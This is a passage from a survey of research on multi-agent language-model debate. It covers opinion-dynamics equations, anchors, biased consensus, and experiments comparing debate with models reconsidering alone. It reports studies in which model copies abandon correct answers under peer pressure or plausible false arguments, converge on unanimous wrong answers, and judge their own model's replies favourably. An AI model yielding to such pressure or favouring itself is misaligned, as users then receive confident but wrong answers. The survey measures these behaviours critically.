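In both averaging and pooling, what moves a member is what it hears. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add a pull that has nothing to do with the other members. Each copy has an anchor, a position toward which it keeps being pulled, whatever its peers say. In their experiments, each copy reads one neighbour's answer, so the rule is:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] + βᵢ[aᵢ − xᵢ(t)]

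The first bracket is the distance to the neighbour's opinion, and the second is the distance to the copy's own anchor, aᵢ. α and βᵢ set what fraction of each distance the copy covers in a round. If βᵢ is zero, the formula is DeGroot's rule. If the anchor is the copy's starting opinion, the formula is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, and the group stays within its initial range. An anchor outside that range can pull the group beyond it.

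Suppose all three copies start at 0.60, with an anchor at 0.95 and β = 0.34. They agree with each other, so averaging alone would leave them at 0.60. The anchor moves them to 0.72 after one round, 0.80 after two, and 0.91 after five. Similarly, in one recorded run, copies of Llama-3.1-70B started with nearly identical beliefs and raised their stated probability of COVID from 0.60 to 0.93.

Pokharel and Dantu tested the rule on medical diagnosis with three open models: Llama-3.1-70B (2024), Qwen3-32B (2025) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). In each run, three copies of one model read a list of symptoms, and each copy named the five most likely diseases with a probability for each. The copies then revised their answers over five rounds. Each model did three runs on each of ten cases, for 90 runs in total.

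The anchor is not directly visible, so they inferred it from how the answers moved. They used least squares to find the values of α, βᵢ and the product βᵢaᵢ that minimize the squared errors in predicting each change, then divided the product by βᵢ to get the anchor. This estimate becomes unreliable when βᵢ is close to zero.

Adding adjustable numbers to a rule nearly always improves its fit to old data, so the important test was on new runs. For each case, the rule was fitted on two runs and then used to predict the changes in the third. Predictions were scored by R-squared, where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score means worse than that.

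| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot, fitted runs | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, fitted runs | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Anchor, fitted runs | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| DeGroot, unseen runs | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, unseen runs | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Anchor, unseen runs | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Runs that rose more than 0.10 above the initial range | 77% | 23% | 27% |
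| Runs in which the group favoured the correct diagnosis | 43% | 57% | 57% |

The anchor rule scores best for every model on the fitted runs, but only for Llama on unseen runs. Its score of −0.94 for gpt-oss comes mostly from one case, COVID, which scored −9.43. Without that case the anchor rule averages about zero, still worse than DeGroot's 0.14. The estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors were typically 0.33 outside the initial range, compared with 0.10 for the other two.

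Even Llama's score of 0.44 is modest, since it leaves more than half of the variation in the model's changes unexplained. The unseen runs also used the same cases as the fitted ones, so the test doesn't show that anyone could predict where a model will drift on a new question. For Llama's COVID case, Pokharel and Dantu report a score of 0.81 in the main comparison but −0.12 in a worked example that simulates each run forward from its first answers.

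How often groups escape the initial range depends heavily on how far outside it an answer must fall to count. With a margin of 0.02, all three models escaped in about 75% of runs, which is close to what chance alone would produce. Each run has three starting answers and fifteen later ones, so if the answers only varied randomly around a fixed level, the highest would be a later one 83% of the time. The 0.10 margin separates Llama from the others, but the researchers acknowledge that they chose it by hand.

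The explanation also lacks a control in which copies answer again without seeing their peers' answers. If a copy's anchor pulls it regardless of its peers, a copy that reconsiders alone should drift to the same place. Without that comparison, the rise could be an effect of being asked again. The prompts could also explain the rise, because the first one included a sample answer that gave its top disease a probability of 0.40 and the later ones did not. The sample may have held down the starting numbers.

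### What an anchor could mean for opinions

The copies in this experiment wrote down their own probabilities, which may not match how often each copy would give a diagnosis if asked repeatedly. These probabilities can show that stated confidence moves in a regular way, but not that a model holds a hidden belief, which Pokharel and Dantu call an interpretation. On a medical question, an anchor might also be useful knowledge that a copy uses more fully on a second look, although Llama's low accuracy offers little evidence of this.

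Opinions are harder to interpret because a single number can combine confidence in a view with how extreme the view is. Someone who moves from 0.7 to 0.9 on "this tax is unjust" may have become surer that it is somewhat unjust, or may now think it very unjust. A medical probability measures only confidence, so the diagnosis results don't directly show whether members adopt more extreme positions.

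In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models starting positions on contested topics, ranging from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and had them post arguments to each other. They then added a constant pull toward one opinion to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with the target depending on the model and the topic. This reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

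So something like an anchor appears outside medicine, but it doesn't have to make a group extreme. A pull toward a target near the middle moderates the group. If members already span the whole scale, the pull can move the average but can't take anyone outside the initial range. Probine and colleagues scored opinions by comparing each post with two reference texts, one for and one against, but they scored a copy's instructions until it had posted. An early shift may therefore partly reflect the difference between instructions and posts.

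A group can also drift because of how its members read each other. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each member's belief as a number outside the language model. One model turned the number into a written comment, another turned the comment back into a number, and the listeners averaged that number into their beliefs. Twenty easily persuaded members discussed an invented policy question, starting from an average belief of 0.50. Groups using gpt-5.4 ended at 0.50 and those using gpt-5.4-mini at 0.44, but groups using claude-sonnet-4-6 fell to 0.15 and those using Llama-4-Scout to 0.01.

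Every update in that experiment was an average. Averaging keeps a group within its initial range only if members receive the numbers the speakers hold, and in this case the received numbers were systematically different. If listeners read each comment as 0.02 lower than its author meant, the average opinion in a group that fully accepts what it hears falls by about 0.02 per round, or 0.4 over twenty rounds. Stubborn members limit this drift because they keep returning toward their starting positions. Copies of a model in an ordinary debate also communicate in words, so the same error could occur there, but nobody would see it without a separate record of what each copy believed.

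### A threshold for biased consensus

A group can also become lopsided because its members copy each other, even if their shared preference is very weak. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Each member chooses one of two options, scored +1 and −1, and m is the group's average score. An even split is m = 0, and unanimity is +1 or −1. The average changes from round to round like this:

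m(t+1) = tanh[b(Jm(t) + h)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. J is how strongly members follow the others (conformity), and h is the preference they have on their own. The number b measures how consistently they act on these influences. When b is small, their choices are mostly random.

Take J = 1 and a slight preference of h = 0.05, and start from an even split:

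| | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| After round 2 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| After round 3 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| After round 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Where it settles | 0.19 | 0.97 |

About 59% of members end up choosing the favoured option at b = 0.8 and about 98% at b = 2, even though the members' preference is the same in both columns.

The threshold is at bJ = 1. Near an even split, a lean of m in one round becomes about bJm in the next, plus a small push from the preference. Below the threshold, the lean mostly fades and only the push sustains it. Above the threshold, the lean grows each round until nearly everyone agrees.

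A group above the threshold can also settle on the option its members like less. At b = 2, a member choosing alone picks the favoured option 55% of the time, so in about a quarter of groups of ten, at least six members will pick the other option in the first round by chance. Under the equation, the group then moves to −0.95. Near-unanimity may therefore be weak evidence of what a group's members prefer.

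The equation describes how many members choose an option but not how strongly they favour it. Serge Moscovici and the physicist Serge Galam used a similar model for human groups in 1991. Deffuant and colleagues objected that the model allows only two positions, while experiments on group polarization measure opinions on a scale. The same objection applies to this equation, because a group can go from 55% to 98% in favour, and so reach a biased consensus, without any member adopting a more extreme position.

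In a language model, b corresponds to one divided by the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. At low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. For small groups, Okawa adds random variation and multiplies conformity by the number of peers each member reads. The sharp threshold then becomes a gradual rise, and the theory predicts more biased consensus when the temperature is lower and when members read more of their peers.

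She tested this on two practical tasks, each with seven rounds:

- In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano decided how to invest $10,000. The measure of bias was the share that went to US stocks, and performance was the return compared with a global stock fund.
- In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of chatbot replies, one written by each of these models. Bias meant favouring replies by the judge's own model, and performance meant agreeing with human ratings.

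At temperatures below 0.5, groups in both tasks settled on a biased answer within a round or two and performed worse. At higher temperatures, such as 0.8 and 1.4, they were less biased. Okawa saw the same pattern for technology stocks.

These measures have weaknesses. A sensible portfolio contains many US stocks, so a high share of them isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The returns cover only about five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026. GPT-4 may favour its own replies partly because they are better. GPT-3.5's preference for its own replies is more convincing evidence of bias, since it was the weaker model.

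It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from discussion, because a low temperature makes even a single copy more consistent. In the equation, a member with no peers and h = 0.05 has an average score of 0.05 at a temperature of 1 and 0.46 at a temperature of 0.1. Okawa also estimated conformity from how groups assigned tasks to "Jane" or "John". The estimates were positive for Llama and DeepSeek models but negative for the GPT models, and negative conformity would dampen a lean in the equation. The investment prompt told copies to revise their portfolio based on others' opinions, so they may have conformed more there. Still, conformity is not an obvious explanation for the result with GPT-4.1 Nano.

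The evidence on mixed groups is more direct. Okawa raised or lowered the models' preference for one option and recorded the final average score. This score ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in homogeneous groups of GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-405B or DeepSeek-V3, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups of these models. An equation fitted only to the homogeneous groups closely predicted the mixed results. In the two practical tasks, mixing copies of a model set to slightly different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance.

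Mixing helps in this theory because members respond to the same lean with different strength. If half of the members in the b = 2 example ignore their peers completely, the group settles at 0.42 instead of 0.97. Mixing members who differ only in slight preferences does little. If half slightly prefer one option, half slightly prefer the other, and all of them conform as before, any chance lean still grows until the group reaches about 0.96 on one side. To prevent this, a group needs members who are harder to sway, or whose opposing preferences are strong enough to withstand the majority.

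## Experiments on questions with known answers

Questions with known answers let researchers count how often a discussion corrects a mistake and how often it introduces one. Early researchers, including Du and colleagues in 2023, reported gains over a single model on tasks such as arithmetic, software development and summarizing. According to Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), these researchers mostly credited the gains to the models' different perspectives and the feedback they gave each other.

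A debating group gets more attempts at a question than a single copy of the model does, and extra attempts can raise accuracy without any exchange of ideas. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Andries Smit and colleagues, 2024) and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared debate with methods that use less computation. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the studies in which debate did not consistently beat a single model.

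The immediate vote that Choi and colleagues used controls for the number of first answers, but not for the second chance to answer that debate gives each member. Controlling for that second chance requires a re-answering control, in which the same copies reconsider the question alone. Three experiments from 2026 include this control.

### Debate compared with reconsidering alone

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,400 questions, with 800 on knowledge and reasoning, 800 on values, and 800 on safety (for example, whether to refuse a request). About 70% of the questions have a reference answer. Three copies of a model answered each question, then read each other's responses and revised their answers over three rounds. In the control, each copy received the same messages with the other copies' responses removed. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and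 Llama-3.1-8B, all small and open.

Across all three kinds of question, debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 88.0% with an immediate vote to 89.2%, and Gemma's by the same 1.2 points. Llama's rise, from 77.3% to 77.8%, was too small to distinguish from zero. On knowledge questions alone, Qwen's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.9%, but Llama's fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. The comparison leaves out questions with numeric answers, so it doesn't cover the arithmetic problems on which researchers first tried debate.

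It also leaves out questions on which any copy failed to give a readable answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so counting them as wrong would have made debate look about three points better than the vote. Many of these failures depend on how much a model may write. Batra and colleagues tried the limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) that Choi and colleagues had used, but between 28% and 50% of Qwen's responses broke off before the final answer, so they raised the limit to 2,048.

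Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran larger groups on harder questions. Ten copies of a model gave a first answer and then revised it twice. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school word problems with large, awkward ones, and MMLU-Hard, which consists of exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In the debates, each copy read the nine others' answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning. In one control the copies revised alone, and in the other they read solutions to unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding information about the question.

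The table gives percent accuracy. The last three columns are votes of ten copies after the final round.

| Model and test | One copy, first answer | Revising alone | Reading unrelated solutions | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
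| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in every row and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. It more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard relative to a single first answer, so it would have looked helpful there if Bertalanič and Fortuna had made only that comparison.

That doubling is odd, because the copies reconsidered alone and with no new information. At least one of Qwen's ten first attempts was right on only 40% of the problems, but after each copy had reconsidered once, at least one was right on 70%. The first prompt asked for a solution of at most four lines and the revision prompt had no such limit, so the copies may have improved because they had more room to calculate. The comparisons among the last three columns are fairer, because all of those groups revised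 their answers.

The evidence is strongest for Qwen on GSM-Hard, which was tested on 1,017 problems. The other rows are based on 100 problems each, and neither of Llama's differences between debate and revising alone was statistically significant. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute most of Ministral's apparent drop on GSM-Hard, the worst result for debate, to a limit of 350 tokens per reply. With that limit, 82% of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard were invalid. They raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for MMLU-Hard but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard.

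Solutions to unrelated problems helped Qwen more on GSM-Hard than its peers' work on the same problem did (63.2% versus 58.8%). Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic patterns. Even so, the improvement is hard to attribute to the peers' arguments when solutions to other problems helped at least as much.

Hao and colleagues tested five copies of GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, on 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Single copies averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote on their first answers scored 76.2%. When each copy revised its answer once on its own before the vote, the score was 77.35%. One round of debate before the vote gave the same score but used 57% more tokens. Debate produced the right majority answer on 107 questions where revising alone had produced a wrong one, and the reverse happened on another 107.

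Debate improved the average copy's accuracy. On the questions where the five copies initially disagreed, they were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after revising alone and 45.9% after debate. But when a copy corrects its answer by joining a majority that was already right, the outcome of the vote doesn't change.

### Why a model changes its answer

Hao and colleagues' experiment also shows how many of the answer changes in a debate would have happened without the debate. They used the 1,040 questions on which the five copies disagreed and for which they had complete data. Each copy answered each question again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. Copies changed their answers in 37% of the 5,200 cases when they answered alone, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they saw those answers with reasoning.

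About half the answers changed during the debate. Of the copies that changed after seeing their peers' answers, 55% had also changed when alone, though not always to the same new answer. A researcher who looked only at the debate might therefore attribute to persuasion changes that would have happened without it.

Hao and colleagues then sorted the changes, counting one as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when alone and adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. Another group of copies kept their answers in both conditions and changed them only after seeing the peers' reasoning.

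| Change | When alone | Only after seeing peers' answers | Only after seeing their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 727 | 349 | 146 |
| Right to wrong | 452 | 295 | 166 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 744 | 316 | 175 |
| Total | 1,923 | 960 | 487 |

Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. But among the copies that only reasoning could persuade, 166 right answers became wrong and 146 wrong answers became right. These numbers are close, so the reasoning seems to have been a poor guide to the right answer.

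The control is limited because each copy reconsidered alone only once. An unstable copy may have kept its answer that time by luck, and a later random change could then look like conformity. The 37% also comes from questions chosen because the copies disagreed, so the model was probably unsure of the answers. On a full set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to "reconsider". Some of the apparent peer influence in other studies may therefore come from the verb used in the prompt.

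Models differ widely in how often they change their answers. On the MMLU-Pro questions where its copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when alone. A December 2025 version of Qwen3-Plus changed 74% when alone but only 48% after seeing its peers' answers, which seem to have made it less likely to change its own.

A re-answering control also can't separate the influence of a peer from the effect of putting a wrong answer in the prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests this by inserting wrong answers with and without a named speaker. A wrong answer moved the model 92% of the time when it had no speaker and 51% of the time when it came from a named one. The figure was 75% when the answer was repeated six times without a speaker and 63% when six speakers gave it. When models switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of 92%, so they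 weren't merely hesitating. A model can therefore appear to yield to a majority when it is partly repeating text it has read.

Batra and colleagues examined when copies change their answers. They took copies that went on to change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. In Qwen, 65% of these forced answers already matched the copy's eventual new answer, compared with 22% when copies reconsidered alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma.

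So in many cases, a copy settles on its new answer before it writes an explanation for changing its mind. It may still have considered the arguments, just as a person who reads a correct proof may be convinced before explaining why. To find out which part of a message has the most influence, Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either its peers' final answers without their reasoning, or the reasoning without the line giving the final answer. On knowledge questions, the answers alone multiplied the odds of a peer's answer over the copy's own by about 2.7 on average, and the reasoning alone by about 6.9. The reasoning often makes the answer obvious, so these are not completely separate influences.

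### How a majority becomes a unanimous group

When three copies of a model started out split two against one, debate made them unanimous 2.7 times as often as reconsidering alone did for Qwen, 2.3 times for Llama and 2.1 times for Gemma. They settled on the initial majority's answer 76%, 73% and 83% of the time, respectively. That is not much more often than the 67% expected if each group had copied one of its members at random.

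For Qwen, the initial majority won in 76% of the groups that ended with the right answer and 76% of those that ended with a wrong one, so a group that overturned its majority was as likely to be right as one that confirmed it. Gemma was similar, at 82% and 84%. For Llama, the figures were 64% and 80%, so its groups were more likely to be right when they overturned the majority than when they confirmed it.

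Debate also made groups more likely to agree on a wrong answer. On knowledge questions, Qwen's copies were unanimous and wrong 6.7% of the time after reconsidering alone and 9.5% after debate. For Llama, the rate rose from 11.0% to 22.9%. When the first majority was wrong, all copies agreed on that wrong answer after debate 76% of the time for both models, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

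A model is much more likely to abandon a right answer when none of its peers agree. Hao and colleagues found 98 cases in which a GPT-4o copy had the right answer, kept it when reconsidering alone, and had no peer who agreed. It switched to a wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing the others' answers, and 96% of the time after also reading their reasoning. When three peers agreed with it, it switched about 6% of the time under either condition.

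Models also abandon right answers in groups that mix different models. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that this happened most often when no other model in the group shared the right answer. Ability alone did not explain how often a model did so. On school mathematics problems, the strongest model (from the GPT family) and the weakest (Mistral) were both far less likely than Llama to give up a right answer.

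Once a group of models agrees, it is difficult to correct from outside. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of models judged whether candidate answers were correct. Before discussion, only 25% of the verdicts were unanimous, and 16% were close enough that a single vote might change the majority. After one round of debate, only two such cases were left. The experimenters then replaced one judge's vote with the result of a check that ran code, trying each judge in turn. This did not change the majority in any of 2,037 instances.

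Giving another model the power to overrule the group is risky too. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites a 2026 experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the whole debate and could reverse the majority's verdict. Only 43% of its reversals were correct, so they made the panel slightly less accurate.

### How many independent answers remain

The effective number of voters, introduced in the section on voting theory, measures this loss of independence. Batra and colleagues calculated it from the correlation between copies' correctness on all the questions with reference answers.

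| After three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

In a direct measurement of shared error, three copies of Qwen that never communicated were equivalent to only 1.31 independent voters, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.65. Debate raised the correlation to about 0.90, so the second and third copies added almost nothing to the first.

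On questions where the first answers differed, three copies reconsidering alone were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.3 independent voters, and three debating copies to between 1.2 and 1.3. The copies look more independent here partly because this comparison leaves out the questions that all three got wrong in the same way, where a committee is least useful.

These figures come from groups of copies of the same model. Different models may share fewer mistakes, and Tillmann notes that in some early papers using different model families was the main source of improvement. But models from different companies may have learned the same errors from similar text, so a committee designer would need to measure how often the members are wrong on the same questions.

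The measure also can't show independent errors among three members who answer every question correctly, because they make none. A low effective number is a reason not to count the members' agreement as three pieces of evidence, but it doesn't mean their answer is wrong.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to measure a different loss, which occurs when a member of the group gives the right answer but the group doesn't choose it. On MMLU-Hard, at least one of ten debating Qwen copies gave the right answer to 74% of questions, but the group's vote was right on only 61%. The researchers interpret the difference as correct reasoning that the group discarded. That seems too strong for multiple-choice questions, because a member can guess the right answer without knowing it. With four options, at least one of ten members guessing at random would pick the right answer 94% of the time.

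GSM-Hard is a better test because a random guess is almost never right. After the first revision, at least one Qwen copy was right on 66.3% of problems under debate and on 70.0% when the copies worked alone. After the next revision, the figure rose to 70.3% for copies working alone but fell to 64.5% under debate, which means that some debating groups lost every right answer they had.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also blame the final vote for some of Qwen's poor results, but on MMLU-Hard the discussion before the vote may not have produced a net gain. Debating copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones, but those percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 copies start with the right answer, the group loses about 7.7 right answers and gains about 7.6.

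### What longer discussion does

Models mostly change their answers early in a debate. Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds, and 70% to 90% of groups, depending on the model, never changed an answer after the first round of discussion. By the end, between 94% and 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. On those questions, a group of debating copies was equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while a group of copies working alone was equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1.

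The Qwen debaters wrote longer responses as the rounds went on, while the same copies working alone wrote shorter ones. A long, lively transcript can therefore be poor evidence that the debaters are still reconsidering their answers.

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) studied discussions that get worse as they continue, which they call problem drift. They gave three copies of Llama-3.1-70B (2024) different expert roles and ran seven turns of discussion on each of ten tasks, with a vote on the best solution after every turn. In 99% of discussions, the members first agreed within two turns, so most of the discussion took place after they had reached an answer.

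On MMLU-Pro, 8.7% of discussions ended with a worse answer than they had after the first turn, and 4.0% ended with a better one. On a set of algebra problems, the figures were 4.7% and 3.8%. On all ten tasks, more discussions got worse than got better. The largest losses were in writing tasks. For translation, 70% ended with a lower score and 13% with a higher one, but the score measures similarity to a reference translation, so a harmless change of wording can lower it.

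Becker and colleagues measure "problem drift" by adding up the change in score from each turn to the next. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is just the last score minus the first. Although the term suggests that the members wander off topic, any discussion that ends with a worse answer counts as drift, even if everyone stayed on the subject. The study also had no control group of members who revised alone for seven turns.

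Eight people read 170 of the discussions that had got worse and looked for causes. The most common were a lack of progress (35%), poor feedback (26%) and a lack of clarity (25%). In one example, a member acting as an English instructor made a logical mistake and the others accepted it without question. Adding another copy to advise the group when a discussion seemed to be deteriorating reduced the number of discussions that got worse by 31%. For weaker models, it raised accuracy by up to 3.6%.

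### When discussion corrects errors

Hu and colleagues' theory requires a "correct seed", a right answer that the others can adopt, but it is often missing. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, some GPT-4o copies gave a wrong answer and kept it when alone. Of these, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

Hao and colleagues chose 250 of these wrong but stable copies to test how much the number of correct peers matters. They showed each copy four invented peer answers with no reasoning attached, and varied how many were correct.

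| Peers with the right answer | Copies that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer rarely prevailed over three wrong ones. Correction became common only when at least as many peers supported the right answer as the wrong one, which is also when a simple vote starts to select the right answer.

Right answers are slightly more persuasive than wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared copies that had the same number of peers on their side and found that 33% of wrong copies switched to a right answer after seeing one, while 24% of right copies switched to a wrong answer. The strict martingale does not allow for this difference. When the peers also gave their reasoning, the rates rose to 40% and 32%. Reasoning made right and wrong answers more persuasive by about the same amount, so it did not help the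 copies tell them apart.

In a further experiment by Hao and colleagues, three models adopted a peer's wrong answer more often when the peer argued for it than when the peer only stated it. The researchers told each model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer stated it and 87% of the time when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. The rates were 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the comparison between models is unfair to GPT-4o.

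**Checkable steps.** In mathematics, a reader can check each line of an argument. Debating Qwen copies on GSM-Hard corrected 18.8% of wrong answers in the final round and lost only 6.9% of right ones. But a copy can also check its own steps, and the groups that revised alone scored higher. Batra and colleagues report their largest gain over the vote, 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B, on university-level questions that need reasoning. That gain is hard to reconcile with the one-point gain on all knowledge questions with readable answers. It may partly reflect first answers that the program couldn't read.

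Discussion could also help if the group contains an expert and listens to it. Batra and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), by Aneesh Pappu and colleagues, as evidence that teams left to organize themselves may give known experts too little weight. Batra and colleagues' own experiment suggests that describing a peer's track record could help. They described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a good or a poor record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to good multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.7 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor multiplied the odds by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively.

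Models give more weight to a member's track record than to its title, which is sensible if the record is accurate. But the experiment used invented descriptions and measured influence, not whether the group became more accurate. Anyone using this in practice would first have to score the members on similar questions.

According to the theory, members have the strongest reason to talk when they know different things, like the doctors who have each seen a different test result. None of the three experiments with a re-answering control tests this, because in all of them copies of one model read the same question. Their results are good evidence against adding discussion to a group of identical copies, but much weaker evidence against discussion among members with separate documents or tools.

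Some answers are easier to verify than to find. A program can run code against tests, for example, even when writing the code is difficult. If someone can check proposed answers reliably, only one member of a group needs to find the right one. The check should then decide which answer wins, or at least come before the members have talked each other into agreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* shows that a judge's check has little effect when it comes after that and counts as only one vote among several.

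Telling models to be more independent doesn't replace a check. Hao and colleagues identified the 20% of cases in which a copy was most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and prompted those copies to be more independent. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably change. A similar prompt did raise accuracy, by 14.6 points, but only when the researchers used the answer key to pick out copies that were right and likely to give way.

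## Experiments on political and opinion questions

On political questions, researchers can only record where a group's opinions start and end. In two studies from September 2026, language models' opinions hardly changed during discussion. In three studies from 2024 and 2025, neutral members took sides, party loyalists sometimes hardened their views, and a population of a hundred split into two extreme camps. But the studies' designs differ so much that these results may not contradict each other.

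### A repeat of the 1969 experiment

The most direct test is in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, which repeats Moscovici and Zavalloni's design. Four copies of one model start with ratings of 0, +1, +2 and +3 on a scale from −3 to +3, which average +1.5. They discuss a question until they agree, and then each gives its own final rating. If the models polarized as the French students did, the average would rise.

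Across 24 discussions, the average fell by a mean of 0.09 points. Three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B, each took part in eight discussions, with varied prompt wordings. In 21 of the 24, the final average was between +1 and +2, as expected from a compromise. The shifts had a standard deviation of 0.56, so the margin of error on the average shift is a little over 0.2 points. A rise as large as the students' 0.28 points on de Gaulle is therefore unlikely in this setup.

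The researchers then tried to change the result by rerunning the discussion with one of five sentences added to every member's profile. According to theories about people, four of the sentences should have increased polarization and one should have reduced it.

| Sentence added | Predicted effect on the shift | Actual change in the shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.5 |
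| You prefer saying what you think to meeting in the middle | Up | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| New arguments persuade you more easily | Up | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| This is a matter of fact, not opinion | Up | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| You care about the question | Up | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| You don't want to hold the group up | Down | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only the last sentence had an effect whose 90% interval excluded zero. This result is tentative, because if none of the five sentences had an effect, at least one would still pass this test by chance about a fifth of the time. Of the other four, the sentence about new arguments came closest to passing.

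The groups of four agreed after a surprisingly low 2.5 speaking turns, too few for every member to speak, so a typical group had little chance to exchange arguments. The sentence about saying what you think raised the number to 6.2, but the ratings still ended up near the middle. A lack of discussion therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

The wording of the members' profile also affected the results. With one version, the average shift was −0.44, so a researcher who had used only that version would have reported a clear move to the middle.

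The researchers considered seven models and admitted the three that ran the discussion properly and left the ratings room to move in both directions. A model whose groups always went straight to +3 would have failed, so the screening could hide the effect the experiment was meant to detect. The three admitted models are lighter models, and their developers' flagship models might behave differently.

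Unlike a student who rates de Gaulle at +2, a copy assigned that rating by the experimenter may have no reasons for it, and the underlying model may hold a different view. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when copies discuss an opinion they already share. One member also starts at the top of the scale, so no member could finish above the initial range, and the average could rise only if the more moderate members moved up. A narrower spread would leave more room above the group. The researchers tried two other spreads, in twelve discussions each, and those groups didn't polarize either.

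### Stated agreement and changed positions

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) let committee members form their own opinions. Committees of two or three answered 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international surveys. One question asks whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Each member first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then replied to each other for four or five turns.

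With every reply, a member recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose, and its current position in words. The others saw only the reply. Before each turn, Qian assigned a tone. On friendly turns, Qian asked the member to look for common ground, and on hostile turns, to test positions hard and not to agree without a substantive reason. Neutral turns had no tone instruction.

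Each committee consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mix of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The table shows percentages for debates between two members.

| | Same model | Same family | Mixed |
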